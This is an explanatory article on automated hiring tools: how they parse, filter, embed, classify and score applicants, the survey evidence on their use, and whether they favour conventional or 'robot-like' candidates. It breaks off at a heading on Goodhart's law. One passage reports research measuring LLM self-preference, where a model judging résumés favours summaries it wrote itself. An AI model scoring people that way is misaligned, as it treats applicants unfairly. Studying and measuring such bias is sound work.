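# Algorithmic hiring tools and the risk of selecting robot-like candidates

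## How automated hiring tools choose applicants

Algorithmic hiring tools, or screening tools, are software that filters, scores or ranks job applicants, either before a person decides or in place of a person. The simplest tools check whether an applicant answered "yes" to a question about work permits. The most complex use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to score a résumé and provide written reasons for the score. Many screening tools run inside an applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to receive applications, filter them and move them through the hiring process.

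Critics worry that screening tools favour people who are predictable, conventional and a little machine-like, and pass over people whose strengths are hard to measure. Others reply that human recruiters do the same, perhaps more often. Judging either claim requires knowing what a given tool compares and with what, which varies greatly between tools.

### Why employers use them

Employers use automated hiring tools mostly because they receive so many applications. They now process roughly 291 applications for each hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting-software firm Ashby reported by Axios (2026). Ashby's data also show more than 300 applications per open role, which would take a recruiter more than ten hours to review at two minutes a résumé. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that a candidate's chance of reaching an interview has fallen by about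 half in five years. It also reports that Employ, another software firm, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before. Both firms count only applications that pass through their own products, so neither figure describes the whole labour market, but both show an increase.

Employers cite the volume of applications as a reason to automate hiring, and applicants' own software creates some of that volume. Fortune (2025) reported that applications through LinkedIn rose more than 45% in a year and averaged 11,000 a minute in June 2025. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT will insert every keyword from a job description into a résumé, and some people pay for AI agents that find vacancies and apply on their behalf. In *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, recruiters complain that many résumés now look suspiciously similar.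 One popular response is to automate interviews.

Employers also automate hiring for reasons other than volume. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. They said automation shortened hiring, brought more engaged candidates to the final stages and improved retention, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. Some also wanted a way to assess school-leavers and graduates who have little on their résumés. These are employers' accounts of tools they had bought, and the ICO did not study outcomes.

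### How many employers use them

Published estimates of how many employers "use AI in hiring" range from about a quarter to about four fifths, largely because the phrase can mean anything from scheduling an interview to rejecting an applicant.

SHRM, an American association for human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% said their HR function had adopted AI, and 27% reported using AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. The 27% covers more than screening, since SHRM lists writing job postings and scheduling interviews alongside résumé matching as the most common uses. SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in the text but 1,722 in the methodology, and it did not weight the answers.

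Polls of hiring managers produce far higher estimates of AI use. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a survey by the résumé-advice company Resume Genius in which 79% of 1,000 managers said their company used AI somewhere in hiring, mainly for administrative and early-stage tasks.

Surveys disagree even on the narrower question of automatic rejection. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports an American survey in which 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before a human reviews them, but its summary omits the pollster and sample size. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent staff by Zinc, a background-checking firm, in which 37% had fully automated rejections. It seems unwise to rely heavily on either figure.

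Counting employers probably understates how often applicants encounter these tools, because large employers adopt them most and one job seeker applies to many employers. About 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system, according to figures from the recruiting-software firm Greenhouse that Axios published. An employer can also truthfully report using no AI and still automatically reject hundreds of people with a yes/no question.

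### One vacancy and 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a software engineering job. The running totals below are illustrative, and few employers would use every step, but a full pipeline could look like this.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The applicant's file | A record with fields for job titles, dates, degrees and skills | The software vendor |
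| Knockout questions | Yes/no answers | Pass or fail | The employer |
| Keyword filter | The record and a list of terms | Pass or fail, or a count | The recruiter |
| Embedding match | The record and the advertisement | A similarity score and a ranking | The vendor's model, and whoever wrote the advertisement |
| Trained classifier | The record, and a model fitted to past workers | A predicted outcome | The past data, and whoever chose the outcome |
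| LLM scoring | The résumé and a prompt with criteria | A score, verdict or ranking | Whoever wrote the prompt, and the model's developer |
| Game or automated interview | Choices, written answers, transcripts | Scores for skills or traits | The vendor, with weights from the employer |
| Cut-off and review | All the scores | A shortlist | The employer, or the recruiter's spare hours |

*Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) found that many employers were already turning to predictive tools to inform each step of hiring. LLMs are the main recent addition.

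### Parsing and filters

Later steps mostly use the record that the parser makes, so a bad record can get a good applicant rejected. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes a parser used at Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and explains why résumés are hard to parse. Many put important information in images or use several columns, which disrupts the reading order. Software that reads straight across the page can join a job title on the left to a language certificate on the right. Alibaba's system combines the PDF's text data with character recognition and reconstructs a sensible order. An employer with a cruder parser gets a worse record, and the applicant may never find out about the errors.

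Applicants next answer knockout questions, which some employers the ICO studied call "kill questions". These ask whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country, or has some qualification the employer requires. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 applicants answer "no" to one of them and are rejected. The ICO does not class this outcome as a decision in the legal sense, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything about the candidate.

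Some questions directly check something the employer needs to know, such as whether an applicant has the right to work. Others rely on a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of what the employer cares about. "Do you have five years' experience?" uses years of experience as a proxy for competence, so an excellent applicant with three years' experience fails while a mediocre one with six passes.

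A keyword filter then checks the remaining 850 records for terms such as "Python" or "software engineer". This list of terms is a simple template, the pattern a tool compares each applicant with. A template can also be a whole job advertisement or a profile of current employees. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) gives the usual objection to keyword methods, that they may not recognise "software developer" and "software engineer" as the same role, so a suitable developer is rejected. Anyone who asked ChatGPT to copy in the advertisement's vocabulary gets through, so the filter partly sorts people by whether they knew to do that. If it removes 250 records, 600 remain.

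### Matching by embeddings

Hiring tools can use embeddings to match synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A good embedding model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, such as "software developer" and "software engineer".

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe such a pipeline in detail in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, and they present the pipeline as representative of modern matching systems. An LLM first rewrites each résumé and the job advertisement as a short text under six headings: role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains. A smaller model turns each text into an embedding. The program then computes the cosine similarity between each applicant's embedding and the advertisement's, and ranks the applicants from highest to lowest.

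Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To get it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. (The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means exactly the same direction. A simplified example has three entries, for programming, databases and teaching. The advertisement is (4, 3, 0) because the job requires a good deal of programming, some databases and no teaching. Applicant A is also (4, 3, 0), while Applicant B, who has the same engineering skills plus years of teaching, is (4, 3, 5).

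- For A, the top of the fraction is 16 + 9 + 0 = 25. Both lists have length 5, so the score is 25 / (5 × 5) = 1.00.
- For B, the top is again 25. B's list has length √50, about 7.07, so the score is 25 / (5 × 7.07) = 0.71.

B matches A in programming and databases and also has teaching skill, but scores lower. The teaching adds nothing to the top of the fraction, because the advertisement has a zero there, but it increases the length of B's list and so the bottom. Without the division by length, A and B would tie at 25. The division makes cosine similarity depend only on the proportions of an applicant's skills, so applicant C at (2, 1.5, 0), who is half as strong as A in both programming and databases, also scores 1.00.

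Real embeddings are more complicated than this example. They have hundreds of entries, no single entry stands for teaching, and an extra paragraph in a résumé can shift many of them at once, possibly towards the advertisement. Yashwant and colleagues also tuned their model on pairs of jobs and résumés, which could teach it to give irrelevant extras less weight. Their structuring step might even drop the teaching before the embedding model receives the text, in which case B would tie with A. The example therefore shows the direction in which the formula pushes scores, but not how much a real applicant loses by having a second talent.

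Commercial vendors publish less. One of the better accounts of a widely used tool comes from litigation against Workday, a large supplier of HR software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes the company's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature. The feature extracts skills from the employer's job posting and from the application or résumé, then measures how closely they match. The employer receives one of six labels: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". The description leaves unclear whether the matching uses embeddings.

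### Trained classifiers

A match score measures how closely an application resembles the job advertisement, which is a proxy for how well the applicant would do the job. It uses no data on who turned out to be good at the job. A trained classifier, a model that learns from past examples to sort cases into classes, is meant to do better.

To build a hiring tool, a vendor needs a criterion, the outcome the tool is supposed to predict, such as performance ratings, sales or length of stay. Hilligoss, writing as a Harvard law student on the OnLabor blog, describes the usual method for résumés: take those of current and past employees, pair each with a measure such as sales numbers or rate of promotion, and let the program find which features go with success. The program then uses those features to make a prediction from a new résumé. Nobody writes down the rule it follows, but someone has chosen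 the criterion, and the program judges applicants by patterns in the firm's past workforce.

The score's validity is how well it tracks the criterion, which researchers often give as a correlation between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). With a validity of 0.3, and bell-shaped distributions, only about 60 of every 100 people in the top half by score would also be in the top half by performance, compared with 50 if they were picked by coin toss. That improvement may still be worth having across thousands of hires, but the score would misjudge many individual applicants.

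Many employers probably don't know the validity of the tools they use. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments. Validity measures only how well a tool predicts the chosen criterion. If that criterion is promotion, and the firm has promoted people who stayed late and agreed with their manager, a highly valid tool will favor applicants likely to do the same.

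### Scoring by language model

An LLM can score applicants from written instructions, without a record of past outcomes. In Xu and colleagues' system, the prompt contains an instruction to act as a careers adviser with 25 years' experience, the evaluation criteria and a few sample résumés, followed by the new résumé. The model scores the résumé's content, structure and language from 0 to 10 and rates its overall quality as high or low.

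The researchers built this tool for graduate hiring in Japan, where employers try to infer an applicant's potential from answers to open-ended questions. Employers keep their real standards confidential, so the researchers took the criteria from published careers advice. The criteria are that an applicant puts the conclusion first, expresses achievements in numbers, avoids typing errors, and sticks to a single selling point when describing strengths. A high score therefore roughly means that the applicant followed conventional advice about applications, which is a proxy for growth potential and perhaps not a very close one. Another employer could write quite different criteria into the same prompt.

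The employer also chooses what kind of answer to ask for. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compare six forms:

- a verdict of shortlist or reject
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés
- a ranking of several

The choice matters because rankings in their tests shifted with the order in which the model received the résumés. Scores also aren't comparable between models. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues estimated the pass mark that best reproduced the model's own shortlist verdicts, and the results ranged from 53 to 73. An employer who switches models but keeps a pass mark of 60 may therefore change who gets through, even if the criteria stay the same.

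### Games and automated interviews

Some employers collect new evidence instead of relying on the résumé. The ICO found that they scored applicants on AI-powered behaviour games, psychometric tests, written answers to interview questions, and interview transcripts. Some tools evaluated the language, tone and content of speech in video interviews to predict personality types. Hilligoss describes earlier video tools that also used facial movements. The ICO saw no examples of emotion detection or other biometric processing among the employers it spoke to.

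A researcher who studied pymetrics, a platform of hiring games, describes it as a response to the long tradition of industrial-organisational psychology (Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview, 2026). That discipline tries to improve how people and organisations fare at work.

One of the ICO's examples is a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of personality traits the company considers desirable for the role. The company believes this is fairer to people without relevant experience, and it could be right, because their résumés would give a matching tool very little to score. However, the assessment still compares applicants with a template, which lists traits instead of skills.

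These tools commonly output a suitability or "fit" score. The recruiter sets weights for features such as being adaptable or resourceful, and an algorithm combines them. The vendor also helps set the selection rule, because it decides which clicks in a game count as adaptability.

### Cut-offs and human review

Each of the 600 remaining applicants now has a score. Some tools reject anyone who scores below a set threshold, possibly before a recruiter looks at the application. The regulator, the ICO, gives the public this example in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Other tools only rank the applicants without rejecting any, and the recruiter starts at the top of the list.

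Ranking applicants can have the same effect as rejecting those below a fixed score. A recruiter who has six hours and spends four minutes on each application will read 90. The software doesn't reject the person ranked 240th, but the recruiter never reads their application, and they hear nothing until somebody else has the job. Nobody chose the cut-off at 90. Unlike with a fixed score, whether the recruiter reads an application also depends on how many other people apply. In a pool a third of the size, which is roughly what Ashby's figures imply for 2021, the same person would have ranked about 80th and the recruiter would have read their application.

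The ICO found much the same pattern among real employers. In one of its case studies, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, because nobody with the power to change the result gave it real thought. Most of the employers believed their tools merely supported human decisions. The ICO concludes in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers automating recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. The 30-odd employers volunteered, so they are not a random sample, and those who stayed away may well be no more careful.

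Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, alleges in a lawsuit that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that employers can switch its AI features off or ignore them. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim go forward as a collective action. It held that a "low" score from Workday's Candidate Skills Match could count as the denial of a recommendation, even if the software cannot reject anyone on its own. The court also said that if the employer alone selects the criteria, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet that the employer sorts. The discrimination claims remain allegations, and the company maintains that its tools "do not make hiring decisions", according to The Next Web's *Workday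 must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*.

Applicants can rarely tell which arrangement an employer uses. For Upturn's *Essential Work*, researchers applied to 15 large employers of hourly workers around Washington, D.C. They could see the screening questions and the psychometric tests, but not how the employers ranked or scored the answers. Recruiters have doubts too. Only 21% were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified candidates, according to Greenhouse figures reported by Axios.

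## What it means to say a tool prefers robot-like candidates

Doubts about automated hiring predate LLM screening. The 2017 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes toward hiring algorithms* asked people to imagine computer programs that score and rank every applicant, and employers that hire based on those scores without human involvement. In response, 76% said they would not want to apply for such a job. Of those, 41% said software cannot capture what an applicant is really like and would overlook intangible qualities, 20% said the process would be too impersonal, and only 2% said it would add bias. In the whole sample, 58% expected computers to do worse than people at giving a chance to candidates with non-traditional work experience. Among those willing to apply, 35% thought an algorithm would be fairer than a person.

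Most respondents (57%) had heard nothing at all about the idea, and the scenario they judged was harsher than a process in which a person still interviews the shortlist. Their answers are good evidence that people were worried, but poor evidence about the tools themselves. In 2023 Pew found that about two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply for a job if AI helped make the decision, according to The Walrus' *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong?* The 2023 scenario was milder, so the lower figure may not mean that people have become more accepting of the idea.

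People who worry that hiring tools prefer robot-like candidates don't always mean the same thing by "robot-like". In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), the researcher Emanuel de Bellis says, "We become what we believe AI wants to see: analytical, rule-compliant, predictable". But these traits don't always go together. An analytical person can habitually break rules, for example.

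### Five meanings of "robot-like"

Saying that a tool "prefers" a candidate means only that it gives them a higher score or a better chance of reaching the shortlist. "Robot-like" is harder to define. *Dehumanization*, Haslam's review of the psychology, lists the qualities people deny to others when they regard them as machines: emotion, warmth, curiosity and flexibility, a will of their own, and depth. Someone regarded this way seems cold, rigid, passive and "fungible", meaning interchangeable with others. Haslam is describing how people see each other, so a worker whom a manager sees as a machine may not be like one at all. Critics of hiring tools mean some of these things, plus others that concern only the paperwork, and they make at least five distinct claims.

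The most modest claim is that a tool prefers people whose work history fits its fields. A tester can check this by entering the same history in two ways. A freelance designer with eleven clients in four years could appear as someone who held eleven short jobs, or as the director of a one-person company. If the second version scores higher, the tool rewards fit, since the designer and the work are the same in both. If the scores match, the claim is false for that tool, at least for this kind of irregular history. A career break can't be entered in two ways like this, so a test for breaks would have to compare different people who do equally well on a sample of the actual work.

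A tool might instead prefer people who resemble past hires. Suppose one firm mostly employs former consultants and another mostly former teachers, and a vendor fits the same software to each workforce. Both versions score the same applicants, who all did equally well on a work sample. The claim is confirmed if each version ranks the applicants most like its own firm's staff highest, and refuted if unfamiliar applicants score as well as familiar ones. The work sample matters because resemblance to past hires can reflect a real qualification. For example, a hospital's past surgeons all have medical degrees, and nobody should object to a tool that looks for one. A tool that only compares résumés with a job advertisement has no past hires to match, although the manager may have written the advertisement with the current team in mind.

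The claim about text is that a tool prefers people whose applications read as if a machine wrote them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, offer a careful way to test part of it. They take a résumé that a person wrote, remove the opening summary, and have an LLM write a new summary from the rest. The same LLM then sees the two summaries, in random order, and picks the stronger. Both describe the same candidate, so any preference must come from the writing. Let $S=1$ mark the LLM's own version, $S=0$ the person's, and $Y'=1$ the version the LLM picks. The raw preference is

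$$P(Y'=1\mid S=1)-P(Y'=1\mid S=0).$$

The LLM may simply write better summaries, though. Xu, Li and Jiang therefore also measure the preference at equal quality, where $Y=1$ means that a human reader would choose that version:

$$P(Y'=1\mid S=1,Y=1)-P(Y'=1\mid S=0,Y=1).$$

In an invented example of 100 pairs, human readers who don't know the source prefer the LLM's version in 60 and the person's in 40. The LLM agrees with them in 54 of the 60 pairs but only 24 of the 40. It therefore picks its own version 70 times, and its raw preference is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Its preference at equal quality is the difference between its two rates of agreement, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. An even-handed judge that agreed with the readers 90% of the time, whoever wrote the summary, would still pick the LLM's version 58 times. Its raw preference would be 0.16, but its preference at equal quality would be zero. Only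 the preference at equal quality measures self-preference, the tendency of an LLM to rate text it wrote above equivalent text from elsewhere.

Self-preference is narrower than a preference for machine-like text in general, because a model might favour its own phrasing but give no advantage to an applicant who used a rival chatbot. To confirm the broader preference, a researcher would also have to compare how the model rates other models' text and human text. The description "reads as if a machine wrote it" is also ambiguous, because people sometimes guess wrong about whether a machine wrote something. Kugle, in *‘Not an email I ever expected to receive’*, reports that someone mistook an email by Rua Mae Williams, an autistic assistant professor at Purdue University, for AI output because it "lacked warmth".

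A separate claim, about behaviour rather than text, is that tools prefer people who behave in a flat, analytical way when a machine judges them. This claim has two parts that need separate tests, one of which concerns applicants. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) use the term "AI assessment effect" for a shift towards presenting oneself as analytical, and away from intuition, among people who think an AI is assessing them. They test for it by randomly telling participants that either an AI or a human will assess them. One of their designs adds a group who describe themselves without expecting any assessment, which gives a rough baseline. If the descriptions don't differ between the groups, there is no effect.

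To test whether a tool prefers robot-like candidates, a researcher would have to give it warm and flat versions of the same answers and compare the scores. Goergen and colleagues point out that applicants may be wrong about what AI rewards. People could act flat for a tool that would have scored them higher for being lively. In Haslam's scheme, higher reasoning helps separate people from animals, while warmth and flexibility separate them from machines, so an analytical applicant is robot-like only if they are also cold or rigid. Flatness also need not be a lasting trait. Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, define "simple machines" as programmed and fully predictable, and suggest that when people consistently behave like them, it may be time to examine their surroundings.

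Finally, a tool might select people so alike that one could replace another. Looking at one applicant can't show this, so a researcher would test whether the selected people vary less in skills, experience and ways of solving problems than people chosen another way from the same pool. Clearly less variation would confirm the claim, and equal or greater variation would refute it. Similar applications are weak evidence. In *Should robots decide whether or not you get a job?*, Taylor describes a vacancy for an economist where four of the better applications began their third paragraph with the same sentence, but the four applicants may have had little else in common.

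A preference for robot-like candidates is also different from employers all choosing the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company interviews the same candidates and no company interviews the rest. Those candidates could be very different from one another, such as a former nurse, a physicist and a chess champion. Conversely, three firms could share no candidates and each hire a team of people who are nearly alike.

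### Four awkward applicants

Suppose a software firm receives these four applications. Most of its staff have computing degrees and unbroken careers. The table leaves out interchangeability because that depends on who else the firm hires.

| Applicant | History fits the fields | Resembles past hires | Text reads as machine-written | Flat when a machine judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught programmer, talkative with people but terse with software | No | In skills only | No | Yes |
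| Database administrator returning after six years as a carer | Up to the break | Up to the break | No | No |
| Autistic engineer with a degree and a conventional career | Yes | Yes | To some readers | Yes, and with people too |
| Charming engineer with an LLM-written résumé | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The self-taught programmer's result depends largely on the tool. A knockout question about degrees ends the application, while an embedding match that compares only skills might rank it near the top. If the programmer then gives clipped, factual answers to an automated interviewer, a critic could argue that one kind of preference for robot-like candidates hurt the programmer and another kind helped.

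The carer is at a disadvantage mostly because of the six-year gap in her employment dates. Managing medicines, arguing with hospitals and coping with emergencies may have taught her things her competitors don't know, but a form with fields for employer and job title has no place to record them. The tool then treats her as an ordinary database administrator with a gap, although she is hardly interchangeable with the others. Her technical knowledge may also have gone stale, in which case a lower score is partly fair.

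A hiring tool can also do the opposite of what critics fear and reject candidates who seem robotic. Some autistic people speak in a level tone or use few facial expressions, and others don't. If a video tool marks down a level voice, it rejects the autistic engineer, whom a careless observer would call robotic. This case isn't an instance of the AI assessment effect, because the engineer talks the same way to everyone.

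An LLM that favours its own prose may well shortlist a charming engineer who submitted a bland, machine-written résumé. A preference for machine-written text could therefore be strong, and unfair to people who write their own applications, without making the workforce more machine-like.

### Complaints that sound similar

A tool can prefer conventional people without discriminating against a protected group, and vice versa. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) examines vendors' claims that their systems assess candidates objectively by removing race and gender. Even if those claims were true, a tool could select men and women of every background at equal rates and still reject everyone with a career gap.

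Predicting poorly is also different from preferring robot-like candidates. An accurate tool will select conventional people if its criterion already rewards them, whereas an inaccurate one may select a more varied group because its mistakes are scattered. The University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous researchers argue* reports both complaints. It warns that AI may increase uniformity by searching for an employer's "ideal candidate", and it describes a demonstration, built by the researchers, in which lighting and clothing change an applicant's personality scores. Both faults could exist in one product, but the more scores depend on lighting, the more random selection becomes, and random selection doesn't favour any type of person. Some objections would apply even if prediction were perfect. *Hiring Algorithms and Choice* argues that interviews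 have a value of their own however well algorithms forecast performance.

Putting every applicant through the same procedure, which is one complaint about hiring software, does not necessarily select similar people. A lottery treats all applicants identically, and its winners are, on average, about as varied as the pool. A rule to hire whoever is least like the current staff is just as consistent, and it would make the team more varied.

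People may dislike a uniform procedure because no person is involved. In *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, Fritts and Cabrera imagine a ballet dancer waiting to audition who learns that the judges are going home and an algorithm will score the remaining dancers from film. They suggest that even winning the place may feel hollow to her, because her dancing moved nobody. They call this removal of people "dehumanization" and treat it as largely independent of whether the algorithm is biased. They also accept that the capacity that allows judges to be moved can make them prejudiced. Their objection could be right even if the algorithm chose exactly the dancers the judges would have chosen, in which case the company would be no more robotic than before.

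### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the critics' case runs roughly like this:

1. Screening tools rank applicants by proxies. (Empirical, and mostly settled by how the tools work.)
2. The proxies omit traits that matter. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement about what matters.)
3. The proxies reward closeness to a template. (Empirical, and likely to vary between tools.)
4. Applicants adapt to the proxies. (Empirical.)
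5. Many employers share tools. (Empirical.)
6. So the people hired are more uniform and machine-like than they would otherwise be. (The conclusion, which is also empirical.)

Premise 2 is almost trivially true if it means only that no score covers everything. It matters when the missing trait is important for the job and isn't correlated with anything the tool measures. If patient people tend to stay longer in their jobs, a tool that counts years in a job will also partly measure patience, even if it wasn't designed to.

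Premises 3 and 4 can work against each other. Once every applicant has copied the advertisement's keywords into a résumé, a keyword filter passes everybody, and a later step decides who gets the job. The people hired may therefore be no more alike than before, even though the applications look more alike.

On premise 5, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that many employers use algorithms from the same few vendors. Employers that share a vendor may still use different tools, since the vendor may fit a separate model to each client's staff. They can also share a rule without using AI. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, Bana counts a degree requirement as a simple algorithm that makes outcomes similar across employers. The premise concerns the labour market as a whole more than any single firm, since one firm can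 hire a uniform staff whatever tools other employers use.

The five premises don't establish that the selected candidates will be machine-like, even if they are uniform. A firm that uses its best sales staff as its template could end up with forty talkative extroverts, who would be uniform but not at all machine-like. To conclude that the tools favour machine-like candidates, critics need a further premise that the templates themselves favour cold, rigid or passive people, or that the omitted traits are mainly things like warmth and curiosity. That premise is plausible for some tools.

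The larger difficulty is deciding what "otherwise" refers to. The natural comparison is with human recruiters, and much of the argument applies to them too. Recruiters use proxies such as the name of a university, and applicants adapt to what they think recruiters like. The sociologist Lauren Rivera warns in Kellogg Insight that interviewers who hire for "cultural fit" often look for people who share their own background, leaving the employer with "a copy of your existing employees". If recruiters would have chosen an even narrower group than the software did, the conclusion would be false even if all five premises were true of the software.

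The effect of sharing a hiring tool depends on how much recruiters disagree. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that each either use their own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single vendor. Every firm that buys gets the same ranking, while the human evaluations are private to each firm. If those evaluations differ, an applicant whom one firm overlooks has a decent chance at the next. If recruiters all favor graduates of the same three universities, switching to the shared ranking may change little.

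A fair test would give the same applications to the tool and to recruiters, and compare the people each would hire. The recruiters should have only as much time as they have in practice. If they can read only the first 90 of 600 applications in that time, then the order of arrival is part of how humans select.

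## Why selecting on a measurable proxy can shortchange other traits

A screening tool can shortchange a trait in two steps. First, the employer chooses a criterion that leaves out part of good work, usually because that part is hard to measure. Then the tool relies heavily on a score that tracks that criterion imperfectly, so errors in the score help determine who gets the job. Both steps make the employer miss good candidates. Whether the employer also ends up with cold, rigid or passive employees depends on other conditions.

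### What the criterion leaves out

A call centre might judge its agents by calls handled per hour. An agent who spends twenty minutes solving a customer's problem for good would then look worse than one who ends the call in five without solving it. Personnel psychologists call this criterion deficiency. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Academies, 1991) defines it as a measure's failure to include, or fully represent, important aspects of the job.

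The opposite fault, criterion contamination, occurs when the measure includes things that aren't part of the job. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) gives the example of a supervisor who rates someone's decision-making after learning that they got a top score on a reasoning test. Knowing the score may by itself have raised the rating. An employer that shows managers their new staff's hiring scores could therefore make its hiring tool seem more valid than it is.

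The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* points out that deficiency also covers aspects of the job that nobody thought of when choosing the criterion. An employer therefore can't rule it out by going through a list.

Firms can neglect relevant traits even when they have data on them. Benson, Li and Shue studied sales workers at 131 firms in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* and found that the firms promoted people for their current sales, at the expense of other observable characteristics that better predicted success as a manager. When strong sellers became managers, their new subordinates' sales tended to fall, according to NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly*. The firms may still have had a good reason to promote on sales, since the prospect of promotion could make the whole sales force work harder.

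### A model with one measured and one unmeasured trait

Suppose an applicant's performance would be M + U, where M is everything the tool measures, such as coding skill, and U is everything it doesn't, such as patience with confused colleagues. Among applicants, both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tool measures M perfectly, and the firm hires the top 50 of 1,000 applicants.

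To find the average M of the top 5%, divide the height of the bell curve at the cut-off by the share selected. The cut-off is 1.645 and the height there is 0.103, so the average is 0.103 / 0.05, or about 2.06. The average U depends on ρ, the correlation between M and U among applicants. For each unit by which applicants exceed the average on M, they exceed it on U by ρ units on average, so

$$E[U\mid \text{hired on } M]=\rho\times 2.06.$$

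| Correlation among applicants | Firm selects on | Average M of hires | Average U of hires | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | M | 2.06 | 0.62 | 2.68 |
| 0 | M | 2.06 | 0 | 2.06 |
| −0.3 | M | 2.06 | −0.62 | 1.44 |
| 0 | M + U | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.92 |
| −0.3 | M + U | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2.44 |

When the two traits are uncorrelated, the hires are average on U, just as they would be if the firm had chosen them by lottery. But they perform worse than hires chosen by a tool that could measure both traits, at 2.06 instead of 2.92.

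The applicants with the most U lose more. The firm hires only two or three of the 50 who rank highest on U, compared with about 20 if it could select on M + U. Critics can therefore be right that a tool passes over most people with exceptional unmeasured strengths, even though the people it hires are no colder than the applicants as a group.

Hires selected on M alone are much alike on M, where their standard deviation is only 0.37, but they vary as much on U as the applicants do, so they aren't interchangeable. Selecting on M + U would reduce the standard deviation of U to about 0.75, because it would reject many applicants with low U.

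A hiring tool that leaves some traits unmeasured produces robot-like hires only if those traits are largely things like warmth and curiosity, and the hires have less of them than applicants would otherwise have. This shortfall occurs either because the measured and unmeasured traits are negatively correlated or because applicants give up some of the unmeasured traits to raise the measured ones.

### When high scorers have less of the other trait

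With a correlation of −0.3, the average hire has a U of about −0.62, or roughly the 27th percentile of applicants. If U is patience, only about a quarter of the hires are more patient than the average applicant.

The firm would still do better than with a lottery, since its hires' performance would average 1.44, compared with 0 under a lottery. If performance is M + wU, the hires' average is 2.06 × (1 + wρ). At a correlation of −0.3, this falls below the lottery's average of 0 only when w exceeds about 3.3, meaning that a unit of U adds more than three times as much to performance as a unit of M.

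Even if two traits aren't negatively correlated to begin with, earlier selection can make them so. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two uncorrelated traits and kept the half of people with the highest combined scores. Among those who remained, the correlation was −0.47, because someone weak in one trait could get through only by being strong in the other.

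This happens in real selection too. Among 1,787 students who had passed a Belgian admissions test for medicine and dentistry, scores for science knowledge and cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13. The correlation was 0.46 after Sackett and colleagues corrected for how the students were selected. Separate cut-offs distort the correlation much less than a total score. In another simulation, two traits started with a correlation of 0.50. Selecting half the people on the total reduced it to 0.05, while applying one cut-off after another reduced it only to 0.35. A series of knockout questions should therefore create less of a trade-off than a recruiter's overall impression or a weighted "fit" score.

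Suppose a university admits the top half of people on M + U, and a firm then hires the top 5% of its graduates on M. The graduates average about 0.56 on U, but the hires average about 0.03. The hires are about average on U for the original population but well below their fellow graduates, so whether the firm "selects for low U" depends on the comparison group.

The same effect can mislead an employer about its own staff. If a firm has always hired on overall impression, its fastest programmers may be its least patient, even though speed and patience are unrelated among applicants. The effect might also explain part of what Benson and colleagues found, because a mediocre seller who still gets promoted probably has other strengths.

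### Goodhart's law

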